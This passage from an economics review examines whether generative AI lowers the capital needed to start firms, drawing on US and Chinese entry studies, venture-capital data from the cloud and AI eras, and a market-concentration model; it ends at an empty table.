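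The margin of error for the 20 percent estimate runs from about 4 to 47 percent. The estimate describes the average industry, not the whole country. It counts every industry equally, so a rise from 4 new firms to 5 matters almost as much as a rise from 400 to 500, and in half of the cases an industry had seven or fewer new firms in a year. The database also records only about 18,000 of these new firms a year, while the Census Bureau expects a year's business applications to produce roughly 350,000 employer firms.

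Bena and colleagues found a much smaller effect in Census data on business applications through April 2025. Applications grew 3.8 percent more in exposed sectors, and applications from corporations grew 5.5 percent more. If exposed sectors supply half of all applications, the 3.8 percent difference amounts to about 8,000 extra applications a month, less than a fifth of the increase between 2022 and 2025.

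Very few of the new firms train large models. Bena and colleagues also classified startups in Crunchbase, a database of young companies, and found that 43 percent of those founded since 2023 sold products that depend on generative AI. Among all such AI-native startups, only 1.3 percent built core models, infrastructure or data, and about 5 percent had little need for other companies' models.

Gallacher (2026), in *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*, followed Census applications for longer, until March 2026, and used an older index of how much of each sector's work AI can do. The table shows nine of the 19 sectors.

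| Sector | AI exposure index | Change in monthly applications, October 2022 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 2.04 | +7% |
| Professional services | 1.71 | +46% |
| Information | 1.11 | +38% |
| Health care and social assistance | 0.59 | +32% |
| Retail | −0.05 | +10% |
| Manufacturing | −0.41 | −7% |
| Transportation and warehousing | −0.95 | −10% |
| Construction | −1.10 | +7% |
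| Hotels and restaurants | −1.12 | +14% |

Across all 19 sectors, applications grew about 15 percentage points more for each extra point on the index (the gap between manufacturing and health care). But the relationship is loose. Applications in finance, the most exposed sector, grew no faster than those in construction.

The timing is the best reason to suspect AI. Exposed sectors pulled ahead slightly in early 2023, then lost their lead for about a year. From May 2024 they were ahead in every month, by a growing margin. AI tools became able to carry out longer tasks over the same period. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, the effect is about 5 percent for each point on the index and isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, so a study whose data ended in 2023 or early 2024 could easily have missed the later growth.

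### Remote work and the pandemic

The industries where AI can do much of the work are mostly the ones where people can work from home. The correlation between the two measures is 0.91 across Gallacher's 19 sectors, which are too few to separate their effects. When he included both measures in a comparison of 82 narrower industries, the share of jobs that people can do from home still strongly predicted growth in applications, but AI exposure no longer did.

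Gallacher replies that remote work is almost a by-product of AI exposure, since both depend on people working at computers, and that controlling for one removes part of the other. That's fair, but it means the industry data alone can't settle the question. The timing again favors AI as the explanation. The big shift to remote work came in 2020, and that shift alone doesn't easily explain why the gap began to widen steadily four years later. But anything else that hit office industries from 2024, such as weak hiring of professionals, could produce the same pattern.

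Bena and colleagues tested whether exposed industries were just recovering from the pandemic. The estimates didn't change when they let industries that lost many firms in 2020 and 2021 follow a different trend from those that lost few. Leaving out 2020 made the estimates larger. A simple rebound is therefore unlikely to explain their result, although these tests don't rule out remote work as an explanation.

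### Cheaper experiments

The University of Chicago dissertation *When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* (2026) measures exposure differently, scoring each industry by how much AI can help with the early tasks of starting a firm. It uses language models to analyze entrepreneurship handbooks and case studies, then checks the scores against a survey of 582 new American entrepreneurs. Firm formation rose more than 10 percent in industries where AI could help more.

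The dissertation tests three explanations for the increase. Its evidence suggests that testing an idea had become cheaper, because the increase was concentrated in industries where founders need to experiment and AI can help them do it. It finds no evidence for the other two explanations, that capital moved between industries or that AI filled gaps in founders' skills.

Cheaper tests of business ideas reduce the capital requirement, but they can raise entry even if nobody was short of money. Suppose an idea has a one in ten chance of earning $50,000, so a test is worth at most $5,000. If the test costs $8,000, no sensible founder will run it, however rich. If AI cuts the cost to $3,000, the test is worthwhile for everyone who has $3,000. Poorer founders may benefit more, because $3,000 is easier to find and less painful to lose than $8,000, but the number of new firms alone can't confirm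 that.

The new firms in AI-compatible industries were also more likely to survive and grew faster. *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?*, an earlier account of the same project by Marchesi and Tang, found no change in the rate of firm closures, but its data ended in September 2023, when most of the new firms were less than a year old. The dissertation concludes that cheaper experiments mainly help people of high ability. In the Evans–Jovanovic model, a lower setup cost should instead bring in some less able founders, especially among people with little wealth. If the new firms are better than average, AI probably helped their founders in ways that have little to do with being able to afford to open.

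### Chinese neighbourhoods

*AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) has by far the largest sample, 12.8 million Chinese companies registered from 2021 to 2024. It excludes sole traders, the smallest Chinese businesses. Cai and colleagues divided the country into 166,156 hexagonal cells of about 5 square kilometres and marked the 10,183 where someone had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019, assuming that people there would know how to use the new tools. They compared cells with and without AI patents inside the same city.

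After ChatGPT's release, a cell with AI patents gained about five more new firms a quarter than a cell without them. Over two years, that is about 410,000 firms, or 6 percent of all registrations. The whole increase came from firms with registered capital under 1 million yuan (about US$140,000), with 7.7 extra per cell, while the number of larger new firms fell by 3.1.

A few extreme cells affect the size of the estimate, including one that recorded 9,678 new firms in a single quarter. When Cai and colleagues capped the highest 0.1 percent of values, the effect fell from 5.0 firms per cell to 3.7 or 2.5, depending on the method. The lower figure reduces AI's share of new registrations from 6 percent to 3 percent.

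A more serious weakness is that the comparison uses numbers of firms instead of percentages. Across China, the average cell went from roughly 1.5 new small firms a quarter to about 3, and from about 2.8 large ones to 1.4. If the same doubling and halving had happened everywhere, regardless of AI patents, a busy district that used to get 15 small firms and 28 large ones would gain 15 small firms and lose 14 large ones, while a district a tenth of the size would gain 1.5 and lose 1.4. If only the busy district had AI patents, the difference of 13.5 more small firms and 12.6 fewer large ones would appear as an effect of those patents. Cells with AI patents do tend to be in busier, richer areas, so some of the estimated rise in small firms and fall in large ones could be an effect of size.

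Cai and colleagues found that the two kinds of cell were on similar paths before the release, but national entry was fairly steady then, so an effect of size might not have appeared. They also found no similar increase in cells with many patents unrelated to AI. Chen (2026), an economist at MIT, pointed out in a discussion also titled *AI as "Co-founder"* that this second check wasn't strict enough, because only 6 percent of cells had an AI patent, while the check used the top quarter of cells for other patents. Chen also suggested that AI patents may simply mark the places where innovation already clusters.

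China also dropped most of its zero-Covid rules in December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT came out. Cai and colleagues' method removes any change that affects a whole city equally, but reopening probably helped shopping streets more than suburbs. Retail supplied about a third of the estimated increase, and restaurants and entertainment also rose. Software and IT services, where AI can do much of the work, showed no detectable increase. We'd expect this pattern from reopening, and it is hard to explain if AI was the main cause. Still, AI could help online shops with product pages and adverts, and business services, the second-largest contributor, fit the AI explanation better.

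### Firms that would have opened next door

A founder who opens in a cell with AI patents might otherwise have opened two kilometres away. Each such firm would count twice, as with the accountants and restaurants above, without adding to the number of firms in China. This problem matters more for Cai and colleagues' study than for the industry studies, because founders can change districts more easily than lines of work.

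The study did not directly test whether founders had moved from nearby cells, but it did compare each cell that had AI patents with the five nearest cells that had none. If founders were moving short distances, those neighbours should have lost the most firms, and the gap should have been wider than in the citywide comparison. It was slightly narrower, at 4.3 firms instead of 5.0. Large-scale movement between neighbouring cells is therefore unlikely, but founders could still have moved across a city.

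The 6 percent figure also assumes that AI had no effect in cells without patents. It would be too low if people there also used chatbots to start firms, and too high if those cells lost founders to cells with patents.

### Who the new founders are

Cao and Bhatia (2025), in *How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, studied 59,642 first launches on Product Hunt, a website for presenting new products. Some of these products don't yet have a company behind them. After AI coding tools spread in the second half of 2022, launches rose 42 percent more in categories where founders used AI heavily than in others, and founders took less time to launch.

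Cao and Bhatia couldn't see who used AI, so they ranked categories by the share of products hosted on quick website-building platforms, many of which now include AI. They measured that share over the whole period from 2021 to mid-2025. If cheap building tools caused a boom in a category, the boom itself would help put it in the high-use group, so the 42 percent figure may be too high.

AI's effect on launches was twice as large for founders without management experience or a business degree as for founders with either. A technical background made no clear difference to launching. On average, AI had almost no effect on a founder's chance of later raising venture capital, but the chance improved for founders with technical experience.

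Yan and Zhou (2026), in *AI and Returns to Experience in Entrepreneurship*, followed about 950,000 American LinkedIn users and compared people whose earlier careers were in industries that use AI heavily with people from other industries. Among former researchers, engineers and software developers, AI exposure raised the chance of founding a first firm by 2.6 in 10,000 per quarter, an increase of nearly half over the comparison group's 5.4 in 10,000. The study detected no effect among people from other occupations. The effect was largest for researchers and engineers with five to 14 years of experience.

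This result depends on how Yan and Zhou measured exposure to AI. When they ranked industries by what AI could do instead of how much people used it, the estimates shrank and were no longer statistically significant. They also identified founders by job titles, including "owner" and "CEO", and people can change their LinkedIn title without starting a firm.

The two studies reach different conclusions about whether technical experience matters for starting a company. Part of the reason may be that people on Product Hunt have already chosen to build a digital product, while most LinkedIn users haven't. Their findings on business experience are closer, and the extra founders seem to be people who can make something but haven't run a company. Bena and colleagues found a similar pattern in Crunchbase data. After 2022, founders in industries exposed to AI more often came from jobs that use AI, and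 fewer of them had been managers or held graduate degrees.

In China, the share of new founders who had started another firm in the previous three years fell by 0.4 percentage points, from about 27 percent, in cells with AI patents. Among small firms, it fell by 2.5 points. AI may have replaced some of the know-how that people gain from a first firm.

### Did lost jobs push people into business?

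If AI eliminates jobs in the industries where it helps founders most, new firms may appear there because people have run out of better options. In the earlier worked example, a worse job offer lowered the wealth a founder needs even if the firm costs just as much to open. Marchesi and Tang found that workers in AI-compatible jobs became more likely to move into self-employment after ChatGPT, but either AI's help to founders or a lack of better options could explain this.

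Bena and colleagues found that founders in exposed industries became more likely to come from fast-growing companies, but no more likely to come from shrinking ones or to take a pay cut when they started their firms. Layoffs therefore don't seem to drive entry among the kind of startups that Crunchbase lists.

However, a growing company can still lay off its designers. The matched profiles also cover the founders of only about a third of those startups, and a laid-off copywriter who registers a one-person business would rarely appear in Crunchbase. Gupta and co-authors found that workers who lost jobs at AI-exposed startups were unemployed for longer and moved to lower-paid jobs, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (2026). Many of them evidently kept looking for work as employees.

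None of these studies separates people who lost a job from people who didn't, which Fairlie and Krashinsky did with older data. Job losers enter self-employment far more often than other workers, so even a modest rise in job losses in exposed industries could noticeably increase the number of one-person firms.

### Direct evidence on capital

Only two of the studies measure anything close to the money founders need. The table gives the change each attributes to AI, with an approximate average for comparison.

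| Measure | Study | Change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New firms with under 1 million yuan of registered capital, per cell per quarter | Cai and colleagues | +7.7 | 2.1 |
| New firms with 1 million yuan or more, per cell per quarter | Cai and colleagues | −3.1 | 2.5 |
| Shareholders per new firm | Cai and colleagues | −0.021 | 1.51 |
| Executives per new firm | Cai and colleagues | −0.016 | 2.03 |
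| Repeat founders whose new firm has more registered capital than their last | Cai and colleagues | −0.6 points | 36% |
| Employees at the end of a startup's first calendar year | Bena and colleagues | −1.0 | 4.6 |
| Mentions of fundraising and deal-making in a founder's profile | Bena and colleagues | −0.13 | 0.43 |

Registered capital is the amount that a Chinese company's owners promise to put in, often years later, so it can be far more than they need to start. A consultant could register 2 million yuan to impress clients and begin work with only a laptop. Since July 2024, a change to China's company law has required the owners of new limited companies to pay in the full amount within five years. That gives founders a reason to promise less, although the shift towards small firms began more than a year before the change.

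The number of shareholders per new firm fell by 1.4 percent, or about two fewer for every 100 firms. Cai and colleagues interpret this as a sign that founders needed to pool less money. But a second shareholder may bring skills or contacts instead of cash. If AI does some of that person's work, the founder can manage alone even if the firm needs just as much money. The fall of less than 1 percent in the number of executives could have the same explanation.

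Repeat founders are more useful evidence because we can compare two firms started by the same person. The share who registered more capital for the new firm than for the previous one fell by only 0.6 percentage points, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Among firms with less than 1 million yuan in registered capital, the share fell by 5.4 points, but that group contains only firms that had already chosen to register little.

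Cai and colleagues also report that the average ratio of new to old capital fell by 7.1 among these small firms, and conclude that the new firms were about seven times smaller. That doesn't follow, because if the ratio fell from 12 to 5, the new firm would still have five times as much capital as the old one.

The employee count is the strongest of these measures for American startups. Having one fewer employee at $6,000 a month cuts a startup's monthly shortfall by $6,000. But as with Gusto's payroll records, a change in the mix of firms could also lower the average, and Bena and colleagues did find many more one-person startups in exposed industries. They still estimated that total employment at very young firms, including larger entrants, grew about 7 percent faster in exposed industries than elsewhere, though with a wide margin of error.

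The figure on fundraising skills is the weakest. Bena and colleagues used a language model to identify how founders describe themselves on LinkedIn. In the simplest version of the comparison, mentions of fundraising and deal-making fell by only 0.02 per founder in exposed industries but rose by 0.11 in less exposed ones, which accounts for most of the gap. The comparison also holds the total number of traits constant, so when founders add AI skills to their profiles, mentions of other traits have to fall.

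Bena and colleagues also argue that founders depend less on outside money because new firms appeared in places with little venture capital. Outside California, Massachusetts and New York, entry rose about 25 percent in exposed industries relative to less exposed ones, but there was no such increase inside those three states. However, most new firms never seek venture capital, so distance from it should rarely have stopped founders. Entry also rose mainly in counties with few workers trained in the industry, where AI could have helped by replacing scarce skills. Founders who left expensive states when remote work became common would also have contributed to the geographic pattern.

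### Less capital in total?

Chen roughly estimated how the shift towards small firms changed registered capital in China. He assumed that the average small firm registers 0.5 million yuan and the average large one 2 million. Before ChatGPT, the average cell had 1.5 small firms and 2.75 large ones a quarter, or 6.25 million yuan of registered capital. Afterwards it had 3.2 and 1.4, or 4.4 million. By this estimate, registered capital across all the cells fell by about 1.2 trillion yuan a year, compared with total private investment of 25 trillion in 2024.

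Chen noted that registered capital isn't actual investment, so the country may have lost far less than his total, or nothing. His calculation also compares China before and after ChatGPT's release, without a less exposed group. If we apply his two averages to the difference-in-differences estimates, a cell with AI patents gains 3.9 million yuan a quarter from extra small firms and loses 6.2 million from missing large ones. The net loss over all such cells is about 0.1 trillion yuan a year, less than a tenth of Chen's total. We can't attribute the rest of the loss to AI by comparing cells, because it happened in places with and without AI patents.

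Chen asked whether AI was replacing large, ambitious startups with small, marginal ones. The fall in large firms could also be good news, if founders who used to need 2 million yuan now need less. Or it could come from trouble in particular industries, since construction had some of the largest falls. To tell these explanations apart, Chen wanted to see how long the new firms survive, how fast their sales grow and how much money they raise, none of which the Chinese study measures.

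### Founders' wealth

None of these studies measures founders' wealth, so a rise in entry can't show whether AI relaxed a liquidity constraint. Suppose that before AI, 100 people with little savings and 200 people with plenty start firms each year, and that AI raises the total by 20 percent, from 300 to 360. If a shortage of cash was the obstacle, all 60 extra founders may come from the first group. If AI only made starting a firm more attractive to everyone, 20 might come from the first group and 40 from the second. A count of new firms would show the same 20 percent rise in both cases.

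The closest substitute for data on founders' savings is their pay in previous jobs, which Bena and colleagues have for their Crunchbase sample, as estimated by Revelio Labs, a company that analyses LinkedIn profiles. The median founder had earned roughly $230,000 a year, and three-quarters had earned more than about $115,000. Most people on such salaries could save the modest sums that typical American firms open with, but not the cost of a software team. Founders' previous pay didn't change detectably in exposed industries after 2022, though it should have fallen if AI had let in many people who were short of money. Income is only a rough guide to savings, however, and the sample covers ambitious startups whose founders use LinkedIn, so it is little help in judging the effect on a cleaner or a bookkeeper who starts alone.

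A better test would use data on who owns a home, as the collateral studies did. If AI mainly helps people who can't raise money, entry in industries exposed to AI should have risen more among renters than among homeowners with plenty of equity, who could already borrow. The French labour force survey records both housing and new businesses, and Danish and Canadian researchers have linked tax records to the owners of firms. Researchers could repeat the collateral studies' comparisons with data from after 2022.

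## How venture capital responds when startups become cheaper to test

AI can also affect entry by changing which startups investors are willing to fund. This matters for software companies and other startups that hope to grow fast, but very little for bookkeepers and restaurants, which almost never raise venture capital.

### Paying for one step at a time

Venture investors usually pay for a first test, such as building a prototype and finding ten customers, and invest more only if the test goes well. Suppose a startup has a 5 percent chance of passing its test. If it passes, it will need another $10 million to grow, and will then have a 40 percent chance of being worth $50 million and will otherwise be worth nothing. A startup that passes is therefore worth $20 million on average, or $10 million after subtracting the cost of growing.

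Suppose a startup has a 5 percent chance of succeeding, and an investor who learns from a test that it will succeed can put in $10 million and get back $20 million. A 5 percent chance of that $10 million gain is worth $500,000, so the investor will fund a test that costs $300,000 but not one that costs $1 million. With the $300,000 test, the investor expects to spend $800,000 in total, because the $10 million is needed only one time in 20, and to get back $1 million. Paying the full $10.3 million at the start would make no sense, because the expected return would still be $1 million.

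The lowest chance of success that an investor will accept is the cost of the test divided by the net gain from a success. If the net gain is $10 million, that minimum is 10 percent when the test costs $1 million and 3 percent when it costs $300,000. The cheaper test therefore lets startups with chances between 3 and 10 percent raise money, although most of them will fail.

Founders whom investors would have backed anyway also benefit. A startup with a 20 percent chance of the same $10 million gain is worth $2 million. If investors compete until they expect no profit, they take half of the company for $1 million but only 15 percent for $300,000.

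A cheaper test can make investors willing to fund startups with smaller potential gains as well as startups that are less likely to succeed. A startup with a 20 percent chance of a $2.5 million gain is worth $500,000, the same as one with a 5 percent chance of a $10 million gain, so both become fundable. If they pass their tests, the first startup's value rises fivefold and the second's rises twentyfold.

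### What happened after Amazon's cloud service

In *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018) used this reasoning to study an earlier fall in startup costs. In 2006 Amazon began renting out storage and computing power. Until then, a web startup had to buy servers and networking equipment before it knew whether anyone wanted its product. Renting cost more per unit, but a startup could rent very little at first and more as customers arrived.

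The study covers 8,961 American startups that raised their first venture round between 2002 and 2010. It compares eight industries that gained from cloud computing, including software, online retail and media, with others that gained little, such as drugs, semiconductors and energy. After 2006, first rounds in the cloud industries fell by 15 to 27 percent, or $670,000 to $1.3 million, relative to the others. The decline occurred across small, medium and large rounds.

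Investors used the savings to back more startups. The number that raised their first venture money grew from about 375 a year to more than 700 in the cloud industries, and from about 350 to 450 in other industries. Investors were also 14 to 21 percent less likely to join the startup's board. An investor with ten companies can attend their board meetings and help them hire, but one who has backed 30 risky startups, most of which will soon close, has too little time to do this.

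The newly funded founders were younger and less likely to have started a company before. Their startups were less likely to get a second investment and more likely to fail. But those that did raise again gained 15 to 20 percent more value between the two rounds than startups elsewhere, and those that investors eventually sold or listed were worth more per dollar raised. We'd expect this if investors had mostly added startups that were unlikely to succeed but would be very valuable if they did. Lower standards alone might also have increased failures, but should not have made the successes more valuable.

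Free programming tools, smartphones and social networks also helped web companies in those years. Ewens and colleagues found the same results when they excluded mobile app startups, and they found no similar shift when they tested dates a year before or after the cloud service arrived. These checks make the timing hard to explain without Amazon, but they can't rule out every other influence on web companies.

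Less experienced founders got money, but with less help. Accelerators such as Y Combinator, which began in 2005, provided some of the missing help. First investments in drugs, energy and similar fields did not fall, but they made up a smaller share of the total, because an early test of a cancer drug still costs a lot and reveals little.

### Startups with work that AI can do

Gupta and co-authors looked for a similar response to AI. They followed 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021, using employees' LinkedIn profiles and two databases of young companies. The average startup had 11 employees, had raised about $3 million and sold about $700,000 a year, but more than half had raised nothing. The researchers used the jobs employees held just before ChatGPT came out to calculate the share of each startup's tasks that generative AI could do.

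Employment at exposed startups fell within two quarters of ChatGPT's release and stayed lower. The headline estimate of about 8 percent is for a startup whose tasks are all exposed to AI, but exposure was only about 41 percent at the median startup and 50 percent at the 90th percentile. At the median startup, employment fell by 3.1 percent, or about a third of one job in a team of 11. Payroll fell by slightly more, which would save an average startup roughly $50,000 a year.

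A fully exposed startup cut employment by about 19 percent if its founder had a computer science degree and about 5 percent if not. Having raised venture capital before made no clear difference. The effect was still about 6 percent after accounting for remote work, whereas the effect in the industry studies of entry did not hold up to that adjustment.

Exposed startups seem to have produced more with fewer people. They were more likely to rank in the top fifth for total sales and for sales per employee. They also contributed more code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work, but that estimate covers only a fifth of the startups and has a wide margin of error.

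Fully exposed startups were also 21 percent more likely to raise a venture round in any given quarter and 59 percent more likely to raise a late-stage round. For a startup with median exposure, the increases are about 8 and 24 percent. The late-stage result is fragile. Without controlling for each startup's size and growth before ChatGPT, the increase shrinks to 14 percent and is no longer distinguishable from zero. Total money raised grew by about 50 percent at full exposure, also with a wide margin of error.

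With AI, these startups needed fewer people but raised more money, perhaps because investors saw better prospects and offered them more.

### Smaller first investments, and more of them

Gupta and co-authors studied new startups through their investors, using 15,830 first rounds from 2020 to 2024. They compared venture firms that had previously invested in highly exposed industries and states with firms that had not. After ChatGPT's release, the more exposed firms made 7 to 8 percent more first investments, but these were 12 percent smaller, from an average of about $7.9 million. Their total spending on first investments didn't change detectably.

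The study defines a market as one industry in one state. In exposed markets, the number of new startups grew 6 percent more than elsewhere, which is about 800 extra startups a year nationwide if those markets are of average size. The new startups were about 7 percent smaller, and their jobs roughly made up for those that existing startups had cut. Workers who left exposed startups were no more likely than before to found a company, so startup layoffs don't explain the increase.

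The first two rows of the table compare new startups in the cloud computing and AI studies. The last two rows compare new startups in the cloud computing study with startups in the AI study that already existed when ChatGPT came out.

| | Cloud computing, after 2006 | Generative AI, after 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of first investments | 15 to 27% smaller | 12% smaller |
| Number of first investments | Nearly doubled, against a rise of about 30% elsewhere | 7 to 8% more |
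| Chance of a further round | Lower | Higher |
| Total money raised | No different after three years | About 50% more at full exposure |

Gupta and co-authors argue that AI has improved startups' outcomes while cloud computing weakened them, because AI keeps saving labour throughout a company's life. But the good outcomes they report are from startups founded before AI arrived. The extra failures in the cloud era, after 2006, were among new startups that investors would previously have refused. Nobody has shown how often equivalent startups fail in the AI era, so the evidence on AI does not contradict the evidence on cloud computing.

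The estimates for first investments are much less certain than those for employment. The margin of error runs from about 2 to 20 percent for the fall in size, and from almost nothing to 16 percent for the rise in number. Rising interest rates could also explain the smaller investments. The annual value and number of first rounds in PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook* imply that the average fell from $4.5 million in 2022 to $3.5 million in 2023. Software is highly exposed to AI, and investors favoured it in the 2021 boom. If investors cut back hardest where they had overpaid, first investments would have shrunk most in the exposed markets even without ChatGPT.

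The average first round then recovered to $4.0 million in the first nine months of 2025. The first rounds of a few model developers are large enough to distort this average, even across thousands of companies. A single $2 billion round, the size of Thinking Machines Lab's, adds nearly $500,000 to the 2025 figure. The recovery therefore does not necessarily contradict the idea that startups need less money at first.

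### How totals can soar while the typical round shrinks

Suppose ten startups raise $4 million each in one year. The next year, 11 startups raise $3 million each and a model developer raises $300 million. The total rises from $40 million to $333 million and the average round from $4 million to almost $28 million, but the typical startup raises a quarter less. AI companies receive 90 percent of the money even if none of the other 11 startups works on AI.

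American startups raised $515.8 billion in venture capital in the first nine months of 2026, 44 percent more than in the previous record year, 2021, according to NVCA (2026), the trade association for American venture investors. AI companies received 82.7 percent of it, up from 65.4 percent in 2025. Worldwide, venture investment over the same period was $698.3 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, according to Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026).

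OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for more than half of the $412.7 billion that American startups raised in the first half of 2026. In the first quarter OpenAI raised $122 billion and Anthropic $30 billion, according to GamesBeat's *1st half of 2026 breaks VC records thanks to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The five largest deals made up 73 percent of that quarter's $267.2 billion. Anthropic raised another $65 billion in the second quarter, although investors had already committed $15 billion of that, according to PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026). Of the money that all other startups raised in those six months, about 71 percent still went to AI, so investors' preference for AI goes well beyond these two companies.

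Without more rounds of that size, the total fell to $98.4 billion in the third quarter, little more than a third of the first quarter's figure. AI received almost two-thirds of global funding in the third quarter, according to Crunchbase figures in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026).

Rounds of $100 million or more have not obviously taken money from smaller ones. The smaller rounds' share of all venture dollars fell from 43.8 percent in 2024 to 33.1 percent in 2025 and 12.5 percent in the first half of 2026, but they raised about $94 billion, $106 billion and $51 billion in those periods. At the first-half pace, they would raise about $103 billion in all of 2026, roughly the same as in 2025.

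The number of deals has grown, so the money has spread over more companies. Dividing all venture dollars by PitchBook-NVCA's estimated deal count gives an average of $14 million per deal in 2024 and $43 million in the first half of 2026. Counting only dollars in rounds under $100 million, the same calculation gives about $6.1 million in 2024 and $5.3 million in 2026.

PitchBook-NVCA also estimates that 5,674 startups raised their first venture round in the first half of 2026, on pace for a record of more than 10,000 for the year. It says AI has made technology products cheaper to build. Worldwide, however, the number of venture deals has fallen by 23 percent, according to *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026). If both figures are right, the growth in small investments is mostly American. Small rounds often appear in databases late, so the global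 decline may shrink as more are recorded.

### The median first round

Medians are a better guide to the typical startup because one giant round barely changes them. The table gives the median size of American rounds in PitchBook-NVCA's data. Series B, C and D are the rounds after Series A.

| Round | 2025 | January–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | $3.5 million | $3.0 million | −14% |
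| Series A | $14.0 million | $19.4 million | +39% |
| Series B | $30.0 million | $40.0 million | +33% |
| Series C | $50.0 million | $74.0 million | +48% |
| Series D and later | $100.0 million | $150.0 million | +50% |

Only the seed round shrank, by close to the 12 percent that Gupta and co-authors attribute to AI. One half-year isn't a trend, however, and larger rounds have become more common over the past decade. Rounds of less than $5 million fell from more than 70 percent of American venture deals a decade ago to less than half by July 2025, according to PitchBook's *Venture Monitor*. That figure covers every stage, so it partly reflects companies that stayed private longer and kept raising money.

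GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records* (2026) reports that seed investors valued the median startup at $18.4 million before their investment in early 2026, more than twice as much as in 2021. A founder who raises $3 million at that valuation sells 14 percent of the company, but at half the valuation would have to sell about a quarter. Founders could have used the better price to raise more, but the median round shrank, which suggests that many of them needed less. This fits what founders in the accelerator trial said about their own demand for capital.

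Dominguez summarises Nnamdi Iregbulem's estimate that new seed rounds value startups at ten times the median for all existing seed-stage startups. But these valuations cover only startups that raised money, so they leave out founders who couldn't interest any investor.

Comparing AI startups with others gives less support to the idea that AI makes the first step cheap. PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator* tracks startups in AI and other new technologies, including some in health care. The median pre-seed or seed round for these startups was 3.3 times the median for all startups, and their early-stage rounds were six times larger. According to PitchBook's *A Fork in the Road* (2025), the median AI company raising a Series D or later round in 2025 was also worth roughly three times as much as other companies at that stage.

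As with the AI-native firms in Y Combinator, these larger rounds may reflect investors' eagerness as well as the cost of tokens and engineers. The startups that need less money at first may mostly be those that use AI to make other products, but the available medians don't separate them from companies that sell AI.

### Whether the bill only comes later

Cloud computing delayed the need for capital more than it reduced it. Startups in the cloud industries raised less than others in their first two years, but by the third year after their first round, those still operating had raised as much. Dropbox, which stores people's files online, kept them on Amazon's servers until 2015, then moved them to its own because owning servers was cheaper than renting them at its size.

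Delaying the large investment is still very valuable when most startups fail. In the earlier example, if the cost of the test falls from $1 million to $300,000, a startup that passes needs only 6 percent less in total, $10.3 million instead of $11 million. But 19 out of 20 startups never reach the expensive stage, so the average spending per startup falls by almost half, from $1.5 million to $800,000. By the time a founder has to raise the $10 million, she also has a working product to show investors.

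AI might lower costs, not just delay them, because it replaces labour that a company would otherwise pay for every year. The fall in payroll at exposed startups supports this, since it lasted until the data ended in 2025. Yet those startups raised more money in total. As in the Evans–Jovanovic model, higher productivity can increase how much capital a company wants, so a startup can be cheaper to run and still seek more money to grow.

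The median Series A was four times the size of the median seed round in 2025 and more than six times the size in the first half of 2026. Some founders may now reach customers on a seed round alone, or on their own savings, and never need a Series A. If so, the startups that still raise one would be those with the most expensive plans, and the median Series A would rise even if no company's needs had changed.

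Reaching the next round may become harder as more startups try. Iregbulem estimates that about 4 percent of seed-stage startups move up a stage each quarter. At that rate, only 28 percent would do so within two years. After 2006, investors made many more first investments in web startups without a matching rise in second ones, which people in the industry called the "Series A crunch". Suppose 1,000 startups raise seed rounds and 300 go on to a Series A. If cheaper tests raise those numbers to 1,500 and 330, a startup's odds of reaching a Series A fall from 30 to 22 percent, but 30 more companies get the money to grow.

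Small funds that specialised in early bets multiplied after the cloud service arrived, but fewer new funds are forming this time. In the first nine months of 2026, only 81 first-time American venture funds finished raising money, on pace for the lowest annual number in a decade, and funds of $500 million or more collected 78.1 percent of the money, according to NVCA. A $500 million fund can't easily invest $300,000 at a time, because it would have to back more than 1,600 startups, far more than its partners could meet. If large funds increasingly control venture capital, some startups that are now cheap enough to test may still not find anyone to pay for the test.

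## Whether easier entry makes markets less concentrated

New firms make a market less concentrated only if they take sales from existing firms and keep them. Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms make most of the sales. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten firms scores 1,000.

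Tiny firms barely affect the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). If three firms each have 30 percent of a market and ten small firms split the other 10 percent equally, the HHI is 2,710. If AI lets a hundred small firms split that 10 percent equally instead, the HHI falls only to 2,701. Cai and colleagues suggest that generative AI may reduce concentration because it brought in many small Chinese firms. But they counted firms and didn't measure sales, so the large firms' share could have stayed the same.

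### How many firms a market can support

A simple theory predicts how many firms survive when anyone may enter. Suppose customers spend a fixed amount *S* in a market, each firm must first pay a sunk cost *F*, and both sums cover the same period. With *N* equal firms, each sells *S*/*N*. More rivals also mean lower prices. In the standard Cournot model, where firms compete by choosing how much to sell, each keeps a fraction 1/*N* of its sales after running costs. It therefore has *S*/*N*² to put towards *F*. New firms enter until that is just enough, so

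*N* = √(*S*/*F*).

This formula comes from Ford and Stern's *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (2011), which builds on the work of the economist John Sutton. In a $100 million market with a sunk cost of $1 million, ten firms survive. Each sells $10 million and keeps 10 percent, just enough to cover the sunk cost. If AI cuts the sunk cost to $250,000, 20 firms survive, each selling $5 million and keeping 5 percent. The HHI halves from 1,000 to 500, and prices fall by about 5 percent.

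The sunk cost of entry has to fall by three-quarters to double the number of firms, because each entrant reduces the other firms' sales and margins. So even in this favourable case, concentration falls proportionally less than the cost of entry.

### When rivals spend more on quality

The formula assumes that technology fixes the sunk cost. Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, objected that in many markets firms choose how large that cost is. They can spend more on research or advertising to win customers from rivals, who then have to spend more too. Ford and Stern show that once such a market passes a certain size, further growth raises spending and the number of firms slowly falls.

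The table applies this model to the same $100 million market. The rows differ in how much more a firm must spend on quality to make its product 10 percent better. The model allows fractions of a firm.

| Extra spending for a 10 percent better product | Firms if setup costs $1 million | Firms if setup costs $250,000 | Change in HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
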